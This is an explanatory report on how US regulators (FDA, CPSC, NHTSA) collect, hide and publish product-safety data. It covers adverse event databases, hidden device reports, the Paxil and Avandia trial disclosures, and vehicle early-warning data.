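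Moving the device reports to AEMS would make them much easier to use. MAUDE covers only the last ten years, with older reports in separate files, and has no tools for sorting or charting. AEMS goes back to 1986 and has built-in charts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note for drug and device companies. The firm expects campaigners and claimants' lawyers to run their own analyses, and advises companies to watch how their products appear in the data.

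The FDA expects far fewer requests under the Freedom of Information Act because its adverse event dashboard is meant to show new reports in real time. Anyone who wants an individual drug case report must still request it from the agency by number. Before publishing a device report, the FDA blacks out confidential business information, such as a product's composition, and personal details, such as a patient's date of birth.

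CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, objected in *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* that it was unclear how the agency would judge the credibility of reports in real time. The question is fair, but the FDA did not vouch for the reports in its old databases either. Faster publication mainly gives staff less time to remove duplicates and errors.

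### How a signal emerges

A single report of liver failure in someone taking a drug proves little, since people get liver failure for many reasons. Analysts look instead for a problem that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides that share by the share for all other drugs. The numbers in this example are invented:

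| | Liver-failure reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 100,000 | 0.005 |

The ratio is 0.03 / 0.005 = 6. If drug A's reports resembled those for other drugs, about 5 of the 1,000 would concern liver failure, but 30 do.

A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The example easily meets all three criteria. The FDA's analysts also use methods that discount ratios based on very few reports, because one or two cases of a rare illness can produce a very large ratio. They are looking for signals, which are patterns that suggest a risk and warrant study but do not prove the risk exists.

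In the table, 3% is the share of drug A's reports that involve liver failure, not the share of its users who get it. The 1,000 counts reports of something going wrong, and people who took the drug and felt fine seldom write to the FDA. The same table could describe 30 cases among 10,000 users, which is 3 in every 1,000, or among 3 million users, which is 1 in every 100,000.

The count of 30 liver-failure reports is unreliable too. Doctors and patients do not have to report cases, and if only one in ten reaches the FDA, there were 300. Publicity can also distort the ratio in either direction. If a newspaper links drug A to liver failure and 30 more people report old cases, the liver-failure share rises from 30 in 1,000 to 60 in 1,030 and the ratio from 6 to almost 12, though the drug is no more dangerous than before. If the article is about headaches instead and prompts 1,000 headache reports,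 the liver-failure share falls to 30 in 2,000 and the ratio to 3.

*Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, an analysis of MAUDE reports on a treatment for high blood pressure, lists both under-reporting and "stimulated reporting" among its limitations. The paper does not compare the safety of rival devices, because MAUDE does not record how many procedures doctors performed with each.

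Even a complete count of reports would not show what caused the injuries. If doctors prescribe drug A mainly for hepatitis, many of the users who had liver failure might have had it anyway. The FDA warns that the underlying disease or another drug may be responsible, that some reports are duplicates, and that the data alone do not indicate how safe a product is. Users must accept a disclaimer making much the same points before they can open the dashboard. The law firm Reed Smith suggests that companies' lawyers use the disclaimer against claimants' experts, who will have accepted it before giving an opinion. The advice is self-interested but statistically sound. To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need a source that also counts the users who were not harmed, such as a clinical trial or a large set of medical records.

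### Naming drugs before the risk is confirmed

In 2007 Congress required the FDA to screen adverse event reports regularly and to post, every three months, any new safety information or potential signal of a serious risk. The FDA posts these on a web page called *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, which lists each drug or biological product (one that comes from living sources, such as a vaccine) next to the suspected risk while the agency is still evaluating it.

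The FDA states on the page that a listing does not mean the agency has found that the drug has the risk, and the agency does not suggest that patients stop taking the drug. A signal appears in the quarter when staff identify it, and its entry stays up until the evaluation ends. The agency may decide that the drug is not associated with the risk and that no action is needed. Otherwise it may require a label change or special safety measures, seek more data, or suspend sales.

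In January 2024, the public learned that the FDA had listed Ozempic and related diabetes and weight-loss drugs for possible links to hair loss, suicidal thoughts, and the inhaling of stomach contents under anaesthesia. Within days, the agency announced that its preliminary review had found no evidence that the drugs cause suicidal thoughts. Later that year, it added a warning about inhaling stomach contents to the drugs' labels. The listing was not proof that the drugs caused these harms, but it might have prompted a patient to ask a useful question before an operation.

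The CPSC has no list like the FDA's. In February 2018 its staff knew of 17 deaths in the Rock 'n Play and suspected that the slope was to blame. The FDA would list a drug at roughly this stage. A similar list at the CPSC would have let parents know about the suspicion more than a year before the recall, with a clear statement that the agency had not reached a conclusion.

The FDA's list of safety signals covers drugs and biological products but not medical devices, and a signal appears on it only after staff have noticed it and entered it in their tracking system. In 2016 Congress dropped the requirement to screen the adverse event database every two weeks, though it made the agency publish its criteria for posting signals.

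### The device reports that surgeons could not see

Screening is limited by the reports available to the person doing it. While Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove a patient's appendix in Pittsburgh, the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for similar failures and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. KFF Health News' 2019 investigation, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, traced the gap to a separate database that only the FDA could search. In 2016, that database received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions, while MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions.

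The separate database belonged to the alternative summary reporting programme. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped to set it up, told KFF Health News that about 15 staff had thousands of device reports to review each month, many so alike that reading them was "mind-numbing". The agency therefore let manufacturers apply for exemptions, which allowed them to send in a spreadsheet of certain known problems every quarter, half-year or year instead of filing a public report on each event. Kessler recalled that the FDA at first published the list of exempted devices, and was surprised to learn that the agency had stopped.

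Companies filed about 480,000 reports through the programme in 2017, and at least 1.1 million from 2016 until the investigation. It covered serious injuries and malfunctions for about 100 devices. The exemptions generally did not cover deaths, though Brennan (2019) noted limited exceptions in *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*.

The agency created other exemptions. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports a woman's pelvic organs, could file one public injury report and attach a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits. One report covered 1,175 patients. Getting the spreadsheet required a Freedom of Information Act request and could take up to two years. Makers of some heart devices could summarise deaths recorded in medical societies' registries, and one filing covered 297 deaths. Edwards Lifesciences, which reported deaths among patients with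 its heart valve this way, said that the arrangement prevented duplicate reports and that the registry tracked every patient. That is a reasonable argument for using the registry, but it does not explain why the public should get so little detail from it.

In 2013 Marty Makary, then a professor at Johns Hopkins, called the reporting of injuries from surgical robots "haphazard" because the manufacturer had filed so few reports. Within months the FDA let that manufacturer file a single report covering about 1,400 alleged injuries. Makary was later the FDA's commissioner when it launched AEMS.

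The FDA argued that the exempted events were already well understood. Shuren, the head of its device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the risks often appeared on product labels and that the programme freed reviewers to look for new ones. That is a good reason not to read 10,000 similar reports one by one, but the FDA could have published the spreadsheets and saved its reviewers just as much time. Kwazneski had not known about a risk that was familiar to the agency. Even Robert Califf, who was deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme. Companies could benefit from keeping the reports out of public view, since their sales staff could show doctors a nearly clean public record.

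The FDA began winding down the programme in 2017, when it revoked most of the exemptions and required public reports of the number of events under the rest. Breast implants lost their exemption in 2019, when two senior officials, Abernethy and Shuren, announced that the agency would end the whole programme. By then breast implant makers had reported hundreds of thousands of injuries and malfunctions out of public view, according to KFF Health News. In June 2019 the FDA revoked the last 13 of the 108 exemptions granted since 1997 and published the old data. KFF Health News put the release at 5.7 million reports, while MedTech Dive reported that companies had filed more than six million under the programme.

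Medtronic's figures show how much a count of reports can depend on the reporting rules. The company reported 1,000 staple injuries or malfunctions in 2015, when it still had a reporting exemption, and 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption had ended. The increase probably reflects the rule change more than any change in the staples' safety. The publicity led the FDA to review the safety of surgical staplers soon after the investigation appeared, and the agency later placed them under stricter oversight.

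Summary reporting has continued. When Shuren ended the old programme, he described a voluntary one that lets companies report some malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in quarterly summaries that go into MAUDE. The FDA also kept its power to grant other exemptions. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, November 2026) describes a new study in *The BMJ* which found that companies had come to rely more on summaries, under exemptions that the FDA had not made public.

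In that study, 11% of the summary reports wrongly stated that they covered a single event, so anyone adding up the totals would miss nearly 12,000 events. The old programme hid far more than that in one year. The more serious weakness is how little the reports contain. In 57% of them, the company chose a category for events with no identified device or use problem, and in 38% it answered the question about the device's fault with "insufficient information". Some of those answers will be honest, but at these rates a surgeon could find plenty of reports about a device and still not learn how it fails.

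### SaferProducts.gov

Most injury information the CPSC publishes leaves out the brand. The main exception is SaferProducts.gov, which users can search by product, model and manufacturer. The 2008 law that loosened Section 6(b) also required the agency to build the site, which opened in March 2011.

Title 15 of the U.S. Code lists who can submit a report to SaferProducts.gov: consumers, government agencies, health professionals, people who provide services to children, and public safety bodies such as fire departments. The report must describe the product and the harm and name the manufacturer. The person filing must give contact details, state that the report is true to the best of their knowledge, and agree to its publication. Nobody needs to have been hurt, because the statute counts a risk of injury as harm.

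If a father reports that a high chair collapsed under his daughter, the CPSC has five business days to send his report to the manufacturer, as far as practicable, and must publish it within ten business days of sending it. The report should therefore be online about three weeks after he files it. The manufacturer can comment and ask the agency to publish its comments with the report. If the manufacturer gives notice that the report is materially inaccurate, the agency must delay publication, but for no more than five extra days. The agency can then reject the inaccurate material, correct it, or add information of its own. If the father left out the model or serial number, the agency must ask him for it or for a photograph. It publishes the report on the fifteenth business day after sending it to the manufacturer, whether or not he answers.

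These deadlines are possible because Congress exempted the reports from Sections 6(a) and 6(b). The CPSC does not have to make sure that a report is accurate or that publishing it is fair. If it rejects a manufacturer's claim that part of a report is confidential, it publishes that part, and the manufacturer has to sue to have it removed. Under Section 6(a), a lawsuit over confidentiality would automatically delay publication.

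The exemption does not cover hazard reports that manufacturers file under Section 15(b). These keep their full protection, so none of the death reports that Fisher-Price sent to the CPSC could enter the database without going through the usual restrictions. Parents who searched it would have found only what other parents, doctors and officials had chosen to submit. The FDA, by contrast, publishes its device reports, most of which come from manufacturers.

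Manufacturers feared from the start that false or mistaken complaints in the database would damage their products' reputations and supply material for lawsuits. In February 2011, weeks before the site opened, the House of Representatives voted for a proposal by Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman from Kansas, to cut off its funding. The database survived, but in August 2011 Congress added the five-day hold for disputed reports and the procedure for identifying a product's model.

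The complaint has some merit. A parent can easily confuse two similar high chairs, and the manufacturer may not be able to ask which one it was, because the CPSC can pass on contact details only with the parent's written consent. The procedure for finding the model number addresses that mistake. The CPSC must also warn users that it does not guarantee the reports, and correct or remove a published report within seven business days of finding that it is materially inaccurate. Each year it must tell Congress how many reports it received, posted, and corrected or removed, so legislators can see how often the database contains errors.

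Like AEMS, SaferProducts.gov cannot give a rate of harm. A popular high chair will probably collect more complaints than an obscure one, even if it is safer. A buyer should therefore pay more attention to what the reports describe than to how many there are. If three parents describe the same leg snapping at the same joint, their reports are useful even if nobody has verified them.

### A lawsuit to keep one report secret

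Companies could still go to court despite the exemption from Section 6(b). In 2011, a manufacturer sued the CPSC to keep a report off SaferProducts.gov. The report, from a government agency, attributed an infant's death to the company's product. The company sued as "Company Doe" and asked the federal district court in Maryland to seal the case, which proceeded out of public view for about nine months.

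In 2012 the judge ruled for the company. He found that the report did not adequately connect the death to the product, and that publishing it would be arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review federal agency decisions. He also let the company remain anonymous, kept much of the record sealed, and released only a heavily redacted opinion to the public. Three consumer groups, including Public Citizen, had objected to the secrecy, and they appealed the sealing. The CPSC appealed the ruling on the report but later dropped its appeal.

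In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, held that the sealing violated the public's First Amendment right of access to court records. A company's fear for its reputation, without solid evidence of harm, could not justify the secrecy. The court also held that the judge should not have let the company use a pseudonym, and ordered him to unseal the whole record.

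The Fourth Circuit did not reconsider whether the report belonged in the database, because the CPSC had dropped that question. The company therefore kept the report off SaferProducts.gov, but the court file describing it did not stay secret. The Maryland decision doesn't bind other judges, and it rested on the weakness of one report. But a manufacturer that can afford lawyers can still ask a court to examine a complaint before the public sees it, a step Congress told the CPSC it need not take.

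## Drug labels and the publication of trial results

Once there is reasonable evidence that a prescription drug causes a serious harm, the FDA expects a warning on the drug's label, a long technical document that the manufacturer writes and the agency approves. Much of the evidence comes from clinical trials that the manufacturer paid for. Until the mid-2000s, the manufacturer could publish the favorable trials and leave the rest unpublished. The cases of two GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) drugs, the antidepressant Paxil and the diabetes drug Avandia, did much to change that.

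### What goes on a label

The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) sets out what a drug label must contain. A label opens with a summary called Highlights. The full text covers the drug's approved uses, its doses, the situations in which nobody should take it, warnings and precautions, and known adverse reactions. The manufacturer must add a warning about a significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug. This standard requires more than a signal in the adverse event reports but much less than proof that the drug is the cause.

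The strongest warning on a drug label is the boxed warning, which the FDA can require for serious risks, particularly of death or serious injury. It has a heading in capital letters that includes the word "WARNING", and a summary of up to 20 lines appears in the label's Highlights section. The evidence should ordinarily come from patients, though serious harm to animals can be enough if there are no clinical data. The FDA can also require a warning about a use it has never approved, if doctors commonly prescribe the drug that way and the risk is significant. Treating depressed children with Paxil was one such use.

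### The manufacturer's own responsibility

Under the current rule, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, a manufacturer that learns of a new risk can add or strengthen a warning and start shipping the drug with the new label as soon as the FDA receives its application. The FDA reviews the change afterwards and can reject it. Changes to the label's Highlights section generally need approval first. Since Highlights must summarise any boxed warning, a company can quickly put a new warning in the body of the label but not in a box. Companies that sell generic copies must match the original manufacturer's label. If they think a warning is missing, they are supposed to tell the FDA.

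The Supreme Court explained what this responsibility means in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). In April 2000 a physician assistant at a local clinic treated Diana Levine, a professional musician with a migraine, by injecting Wyeth's nausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein. Some of it reached an artery, where it causes gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. The label warned of gangrene but had no specific warning about this method of injection, although giving the drug through a saline drip almost entirely removes the risk. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for her settlement with the clinic.

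Wyeth argued that a state jury could not find its label inadequate because the FDA had approved it. Six justices rejected this argument. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the manufacturer bears responsibility for its label "at all times", and that FDA approval does not show that the agency would have refused a stronger warning. At least 20 earlier Phenergan injections had led to gangrene and amputation, and Wyeth had known of the first case since 1967. It could have analysed these cases and added a warning, because a new analysis of old data counts as new information.

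Wyeth's best argument was that the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for all patients, while a jury sees one injured person. But in this case the FDA had exercised little expert judgment for the jury to override. The FDA suggested new wording in 1987 and Wyeth submitted it in 1988. The agency did not take the matter up again until 1996, when it told Wyeth to keep the old text. The state courts found that the new wording would have been no stronger, and the trial judge saw no evidence that either the FDA or Wyeth had given the method of injection more than "passing attention". Under the ruling, a manufacturer can still defend itself with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the warning.

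### Ordering a change on a deadline

When Levine was injured, the FDA had no power to order a label change. It could request one and negotiate with the company, often for a long time. If the company refused, the agency could publicise the risk itself, argue that the label was unlawful without the warning, or start proceedings to take the drug off the market, which would deprive the patients it was helping. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 authorized the agency to order a change to a prescription drug's label when it learns of a serious new risk.

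FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013) sets out the timetable for adding a warning to a drug's label. The agency sends the company proposed wording, and the company has 30 days to submit a new label or explain why none is needed. If they disagree, they have another 30 days to discuss it, and the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order. The company must submit the change within 15 days of the order, unless it appeals within five days. A company that argues at every stage but doesn't appeal can delay a warning for about 90 days, or about 120 if the FDA extends the discussion once. The agency expected to issue very few orders, presumably because a company that knows it will be ordered to change the label has little reason to prolong the dispute.

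The public may not hear about any of this until it is over. If the first letter concerns one company's drug, the FDA treats it as confidential commercial information and doesn't post it, though it does post the revised label. If the letter concerns several companies' drugs, the FDA posts it online so that people learn of the risk quickly. The number of companies selling a drug doesn't seem to affect how soon patients need to know about its risks. The agency's quarterly list of signals partly fills the gap, since it may already have included the drug.

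### Paxil and the trials that GSK kept back

The FDA can put a risk on a drug label only if someone has found it, and doctors need to see the trials to check the FDA's judgment. In the 1990s the company that became GSK began testing Paxil in children and adolescents. According to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*, five of the trials were meant to qualify for a six-month patent extension under a federal law that encouraged companies to test their products in children. The law did not ensure that doctors would see the results.

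The company ran at least five such trials and published one, known as Study 329, which had mixed results. The others did not show that Paxil worked, and they suggested that it might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour. *Registering transparency*, a history of trial registration, quotes a 1998 internal memo advising that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to say that efficacy had not been demonstrated. The article on Study 329, published in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, included figures on suicidal risk in a table but concluded that Paxil was well tolerated and effective in adolescents.

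No federal law then required companies to publish their trial results, so Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GSK for fraud in June 2004. GSK called the charge unfounded. In August, its spokeswoman said the company had already released the data in posters, at meetings and in letters to doctors, and was settling to avoid the cost of a long case, according to CBS News' *Glaxo Settles Paxil Lawsuit*.

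GSK paid $2.5 million, a trivial sum for a firm of its size. More importantly, it agreed to create a public online register summarizing every trial it had conducted since 27 December 2000, including side effects and whether the trial had ended early. It had to add new trials within ten months of completion. Its promise to post earlier trials covered only those it considered medically significant.

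Other companies had also published selectively. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes Whittington and colleagues' review of Paxil and similar antidepressants in depressed children. The published trials made some of the drugs look worth the risk. When the reviewers added the unpublished trials, the risks appeared to outweigh the benefits for every drug they examined except fluoxetine (Prozac).

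In 2004 the FDA called for a boxed warning on antidepressants about suicidal thinking and behaviour in children and adolescents. The warning's original text cited 24 short trials with more than 4,400 patients, in which about 4% of patients on the drugs had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. No one in those trials died by suicide.

In 2015 independent researchers published a reanalysis of Study 329, for which they had the original case forms of about a third of the 275 participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that they found events recorded under mild terms such as "mood lability" that they thought should have counted as suicidality, and concluded that the study showed neither efficacy nor safety. The journal that published the original article did not attach a formal expression of concern to it until the autumn of 2025, shortly after a lawyer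 sued the journal's owner and publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then other papers had cited the article 451 times. A judge has since dismissed the suit, which sought to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

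### Avandia and the register

GSK opened its clinical trial register on 1 September 2004 with results from 65 trials of Avandia, the brand name of rosiglitazone. Thirty employees had spent a month preparing them. The FDA had approved Avandia in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Most people with diabetes die of heart disease, but the early trials were too small to show how the drug affected the heart.

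Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, became worried about Avandia (rosiglitazone) in late 2006. In two large new trials, DREAM (15 against 9) and ADOPT, patients on the drug had more heart attacks than the comparison groups, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Nissen found five older trials on the FDA's website, but there were still too few data to support a conclusion. He discovered GSK's trial register in late April 2007, according to his *Oral Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) was online by 21 May. It combined 42 trials, of which 35 came from the register, and GSK had never published 26 of those 35 in a journal.

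The method of combining the trials matters, because simply adding up the patients is misleading. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on Avandia (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 others (0.59%), which makes Avandia look slightly safer. But ADOPT, a long trial with more time for heart attacks to occur, had twice as many patients in its comparison groups as on Avandia, while most of the smaller trials had more patients on Avandia. The raw totals therefore partly compare long trials with short ones.

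Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which compares the groups within each trial before combining the trials. Suppose 200 people get the drug, 100 get something else, and three of the 300 have heart attacks. If the drug makes no difference, we would expect two of the three to be in the drug group. If all three are, that trial has an excess of one. The method adds up the excesses from all the trials and divides by the sum of their variances, which measure how much each excess would vary by chance alone. The result is the logarithm of the odds ratio.

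The odds ratio for heart attack was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98. Because heart attacks were rare, this means roughly 43% more of them, or about two extra per 1,000 patients in trials that mostly lasted a year or less. For death from cardiovascular causes, the odds ratio was 1.64, but the interval ran from 0.98 to 2.74, so chance was a possible explanation. The p-value for heart attacks was 0.03, which means that a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Nissen made a common mistake when he told Congress it meant a 97% probability that the results were not due to chance.

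Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that their result was fragile. The trials had not been designed to study the heart, most did not independently verify which events were heart attacks, and reclassifying a few cases could have changed the ratio. A later paper on statistical methods, *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, describes a larger set of 54 Avandia trials that the FDA received in 2010. In 15 of them nobody had a major cardiovascular event, and in another 21 only one group in each trial had any.

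GSK and the FDA could do a better analysis, since both had data on individual patients. By the time Nissen testified, both had run their own analyses and found an increase in risk, which the FDA put at about 40%, but neither had published its full analysis. GSK also had a financial reason to stay silent. It had once projected that it would lose $600 million between 2002 and 2004 if poor study results became public, according to a document that *The New York Times* obtained and Good Morning America reported. GSK has denied suppressing negative data, and in its reply to a critical Senate staff report it pointed out that it had posted its trial results publicly. That is true, and Nissen could not have written the paper without those results. But he found them more than two and a half years after GSK started posting them, so publication was only useful once a specialist who suspected a problem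 went looking.

#### How the finding weakened

In July 2007 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the evidence showed an increased risk from Avandia, and the drug received a boxed warning that year about reduced blood flow to the heart. In 2010 European regulators took it off the market, and the FDA restricted it so severely that few American patients could start taking it.

By then GSK had finished RECORD, a trial of 4,447 patients that European regulators had requested in 2000 to study this question. Its final results came out in 2009. The table shows its heart attack figures beside the earlier ones. The hazard ratio in the last row also accounts for when events happened, but for rare events the two kinds of ratio are close enough to compare.

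| Evidence | Ratio for heart attack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 1.43 (odds ratio) | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| The same trials plus RECORD's interim results | 1.35 (odds ratio) | 1.04 to 1.75 |
| RECORD alone, final results | 1.14 (hazard ratio) | 0.80 to 1.63 |

The middle row comes from *Rosiglitazone*, a re-analysis that tested how much the result depended on the statistical method, and the last row comes from *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. RECORD's main measure, which combined cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, was almost equal in the two groups, with a ratio of 0.99. Adding the interim results to the pooled data also reduced the apparent excess of cardiovascular deaths, from an odds ratio of 1.64 to 1.08.

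The FDA asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-examine RECORD's data, and Duke confirmed the original findings (*Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*). Duke's results were still unpublished in May 2013, less than two weeks before a hearing on them. NEJM (2013) noted on its blog that the FDA would normally release such material two days before the hearing. That November the agency announced that it would lift most of the restrictions on rosiglitazone.

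RECORD's result for heart attacks is consistent with Nissen and Wolski's estimate of 43% more, because its interval runs from 20% fewer to 63% more. The trial also showed that Avandia was unlikely to have a large effect on cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions taken together, though the drug did increase heart failure. The 2007 paper had asked patients and doctors to weigh the risk carefully and called for better data, and that advice still looks reasonable. The FDA's 2010 restrictions are harder to defend, because the best trial of the question had already failed to confirm the danger.

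### The duty to post results since 2007

People had been calling for trial registers since at least 1974. A 1997 law created the federal website ClinicalTrials.gov, but companies often ignored it. Turner (2004), in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, cited a check that found only 48% of 127 company-sponsored cancer trials that should have been on the site. Turner, who had reviewed psychiatric drugs for the FDA, argued that the agency already had a better database, since it receives companies' trials whether or not a journal publishes them.

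Congress strengthened the public trial registry in the same 2007 act that let the FDA order label changes. The act requires sponsors to register most drug and device trials, apart from the earliest small safety studies, and to post summary results, generally within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. Sponsors that fail to post can face daily fines and lose federal grants, but the FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

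Settlements have sometimes required more than the statute does. In 2012 GSK agreed with a group of states to post summaries of its diabetes trials within eight months, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Connecticut Joins 90 Million Settlement with GlaxoSmithKline*.

A trial summary depends on the sponsor's decisions about what to count. Nissen could pool 42 summaries, but he couldn't check whether each reported heart attack really was one. If a company records a suicidal act as "mood lability", the posted table will repeat the error. In Study 329, this problem came to light only through the original case forms. Outsiders seldom get such detailed documents, as the science writer's failed suit over the muscular dystrophy drug showed.

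### Whether boxed warnings change what doctors do

According to MDedge, a news service for physicians, there is no reliable way to make sure doctors know about a boxed warning, especially when the FDA adds it years after they started prescribing the drug. Avandia's prescriptions fell steeply in 2007, but the fall began soon after Nissen and Wolski's paper made the news, before the label carried the boxed heart attack warning, so the box cannot have been the main cause at first.

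Antidepressant prescriptions for young people also fell in the United States after the FDA's warnings. The drop may have done harm, because untreated depression is itself a cause of suicide. But the boxed warning came in the same year as the Paxil lawsuit and heavy press coverage, which could also have frightened parents and doctors. That makes it very difficult to say how much of the drop the warning caused, or to blame it for what happened to patients who went untreated.

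Dawson and Pies (2026) argue in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that the drugs appear to protect adults against suicide overall and do not increase completed suicides among the young. If they are right, any patient whom the warning deterred from taking an effective drug was harmed. The warning could still be accurate, since it concerned suicidal thoughts and behaviour, which are far more common than suicide. But readers do not always notice this difference, and some mistake what the warning is about. Dawson and Pies quote the Secretary of Health and Human Services telling Congress that the box warns of "suicidal, homicidal behavior", which they point out is inaccurate.

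## Vehicle defects, recalls and early-warning data

When a car has a safety defect, the manufacturer has to notify the owners and offer a free remedy, whereas a boxed warning on a drug helps patients only if their doctors read it. Since 2003, manufacturers have also given NHTSA a great deal of information before anyone has established a defect, and much of it stays private. In the system's best-known failure, the General Motors ignition switch, the agency's staff missed evidence in both the public and the private files.

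### From defect report to owner's letter

A manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of determining that it affects safety. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) lists what the report must contain. The first version has to identify the vehicles and describe the fault and the risk. The company can add other details once it has confirmed them, including the number of vehicles, the share likely to have the fault, the repair plan and the dates for notifying owners. It must also supply a chronology of the events behind its decision, with a summary of the warranty claims and field reports and the dates it received them. Readers can use the chronology to judge whether the company should have decided sooner.

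The notices tell owners that the car has a safety defect and that the remedy is free. If the company expects to send them more than two weeks late, it must tell NHTSA why. A notice that breaks the agency's rules is itself a violation of the vehicle safety act, according to CustomsMobile's *Conformity to statutory requirements*, a copy of the regulation. However, the National Association of Attorneys General cites a 2011 finding by Congress's audit office that NHTSA could make manufacturers notify owners but not used-car dealers.

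The public can often learn of a suspected defect before a recall, because NHTSA's database includes the agency's investigations as well as complaints. If the agency concludes that a defect exists, it must immediately notify the manufacturer and make its evidence available to any interested person. Outsiders can also present their views at the hearing that precedes a recall order.

NHTSA is free to name a product, and in some cases it must. The Secretary of Transportation must disclose information about a defect, even if no one has asked for it, if the Secretary decides that the information will help to carry out the law on notices and remedies.

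Takata's airbags are the usual example of why NHTSA's freedom to share safety information matters. Their inflators could burst and throw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. David Friedman, the former acting head of NHTSA, told Congress that the agency could call for the recall of millions of them "because we had the freedom to share what we knew." The National Association of Attorneys General thinks this freedom was probably instrumental. Friedman was defending his own agency's record, but his argument is sensible, since a company resisting a recall has less to gain from delay once its customers know about the danger.

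The system's weak point is when the five-day reporting period begins. Unlike the CPSC's rule, the vehicle rule counts from the determination that a defect is safety-related, which the manufacturer normally makes itself. A company can therefore delay the report by delaying the decision, though it risks prosecution if the delay is discovered.

### Firestone tyres and the TREAD Act

Before 2000, manufacturers had to send NHTSA little information until they had decided that a defect existed. The agency received public complaints and copies of manufacturers' technical bulletins to dealers, but these were not enough for it to identify the defects in Firestone tyres fitted to Ford Explorers. Many people died before NHTSA opened an investigation and Firestone recalled the tyres. The Los Angeles Times' *Accident data to be released* puts the number killed in the resulting rollovers at several hundred.

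Congress responded in November 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which required the Department of Transportation to write a rule making manufacturers report information that might reveal a defect early. The department issued the rule in 2002, and reporting began in late 2003.

The full duties apply to makers of child seats, makers of all but low-volume tyres, and vehicle manufacturers above a size threshold, which was 500 vehicles a year in the original rule. These companies report every quarter. They must describe each claim against them for a death or injury, and each notice alleging that a possible defect caused one. For less serious matters, they mostly send totals. A car maker counts the complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and field reports about certain systems, such as steering, seat belts and airbags. A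 field report is an account of a problem from the company's own staff, a dealer or a fleet operator. The company must also send copies of field reports, except those from dealers.

From 2004 to 2006, about 60 makers of cars and other light vehicles reported nearly 163 million warranty claims and 9.5 million consumer complaints, and sent over half a million field reports in full.

### What NHTSA keeps private, and why

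NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2007) determined which early-warning data the public may see. The agency decided this by category, so a company does not have to request confidentiality each time it reports.

| Early-warning data | Treatment under the 2007 rule |
|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Public unless the company wins an individual request for secrecy; NHTSA removes the last six characters of the vehicle identification number to protect privacy |
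| Property damage claims | No blanket secrecy; the company may make an individual request |
| Consumer complaints to the manufacturer | Confidential |
| Warranty claims | Confidential |
| Field reports, both numbers and copies | Confidential |
| Production numbers | Confidential, except for light vehicles |
| Tyres built to the same internal specification but sold under different names | Confidential |

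The rule does not affect complaints that people send to NHTSA, although many public commenters on the proposal thought these would disappear from the agency's website. If a driver tells NHTSA that her engine cut out on the motorway, her complaint goes into the public database, whereas a complaint made only to the manufacturer is counted in a quarterly figure that the public never sees.

NHTSA relied on Exemption 4, which then still depended mainly on the test of substantial competitive harm. It used an example from the truck makers to explain how disclosing production numbers could cause such harm. A company deciding whether to offer a petrol engine in a medium-sized truck could look up how many petrol trucks its rivals had sold, and learn from their investment without taking the risk. Tyre makers, which can switch production quickly, feared that competitors would see which sizes they were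 short of. The agency excluded light vehicles because their production figures were already public.

These commercial worries are reasonable, but NHTSA could not weigh them against the value of the information to drivers, because the D.C. Circuit had ruled in 1999 that the test already reflected that balance. Secrecy also harms safety. Without production numbers, nobody outside the agency can calculate a child seat's injury rate from the injury reports, and a driver who hears that one tyre is failing cannot find out which other brands share its construction.

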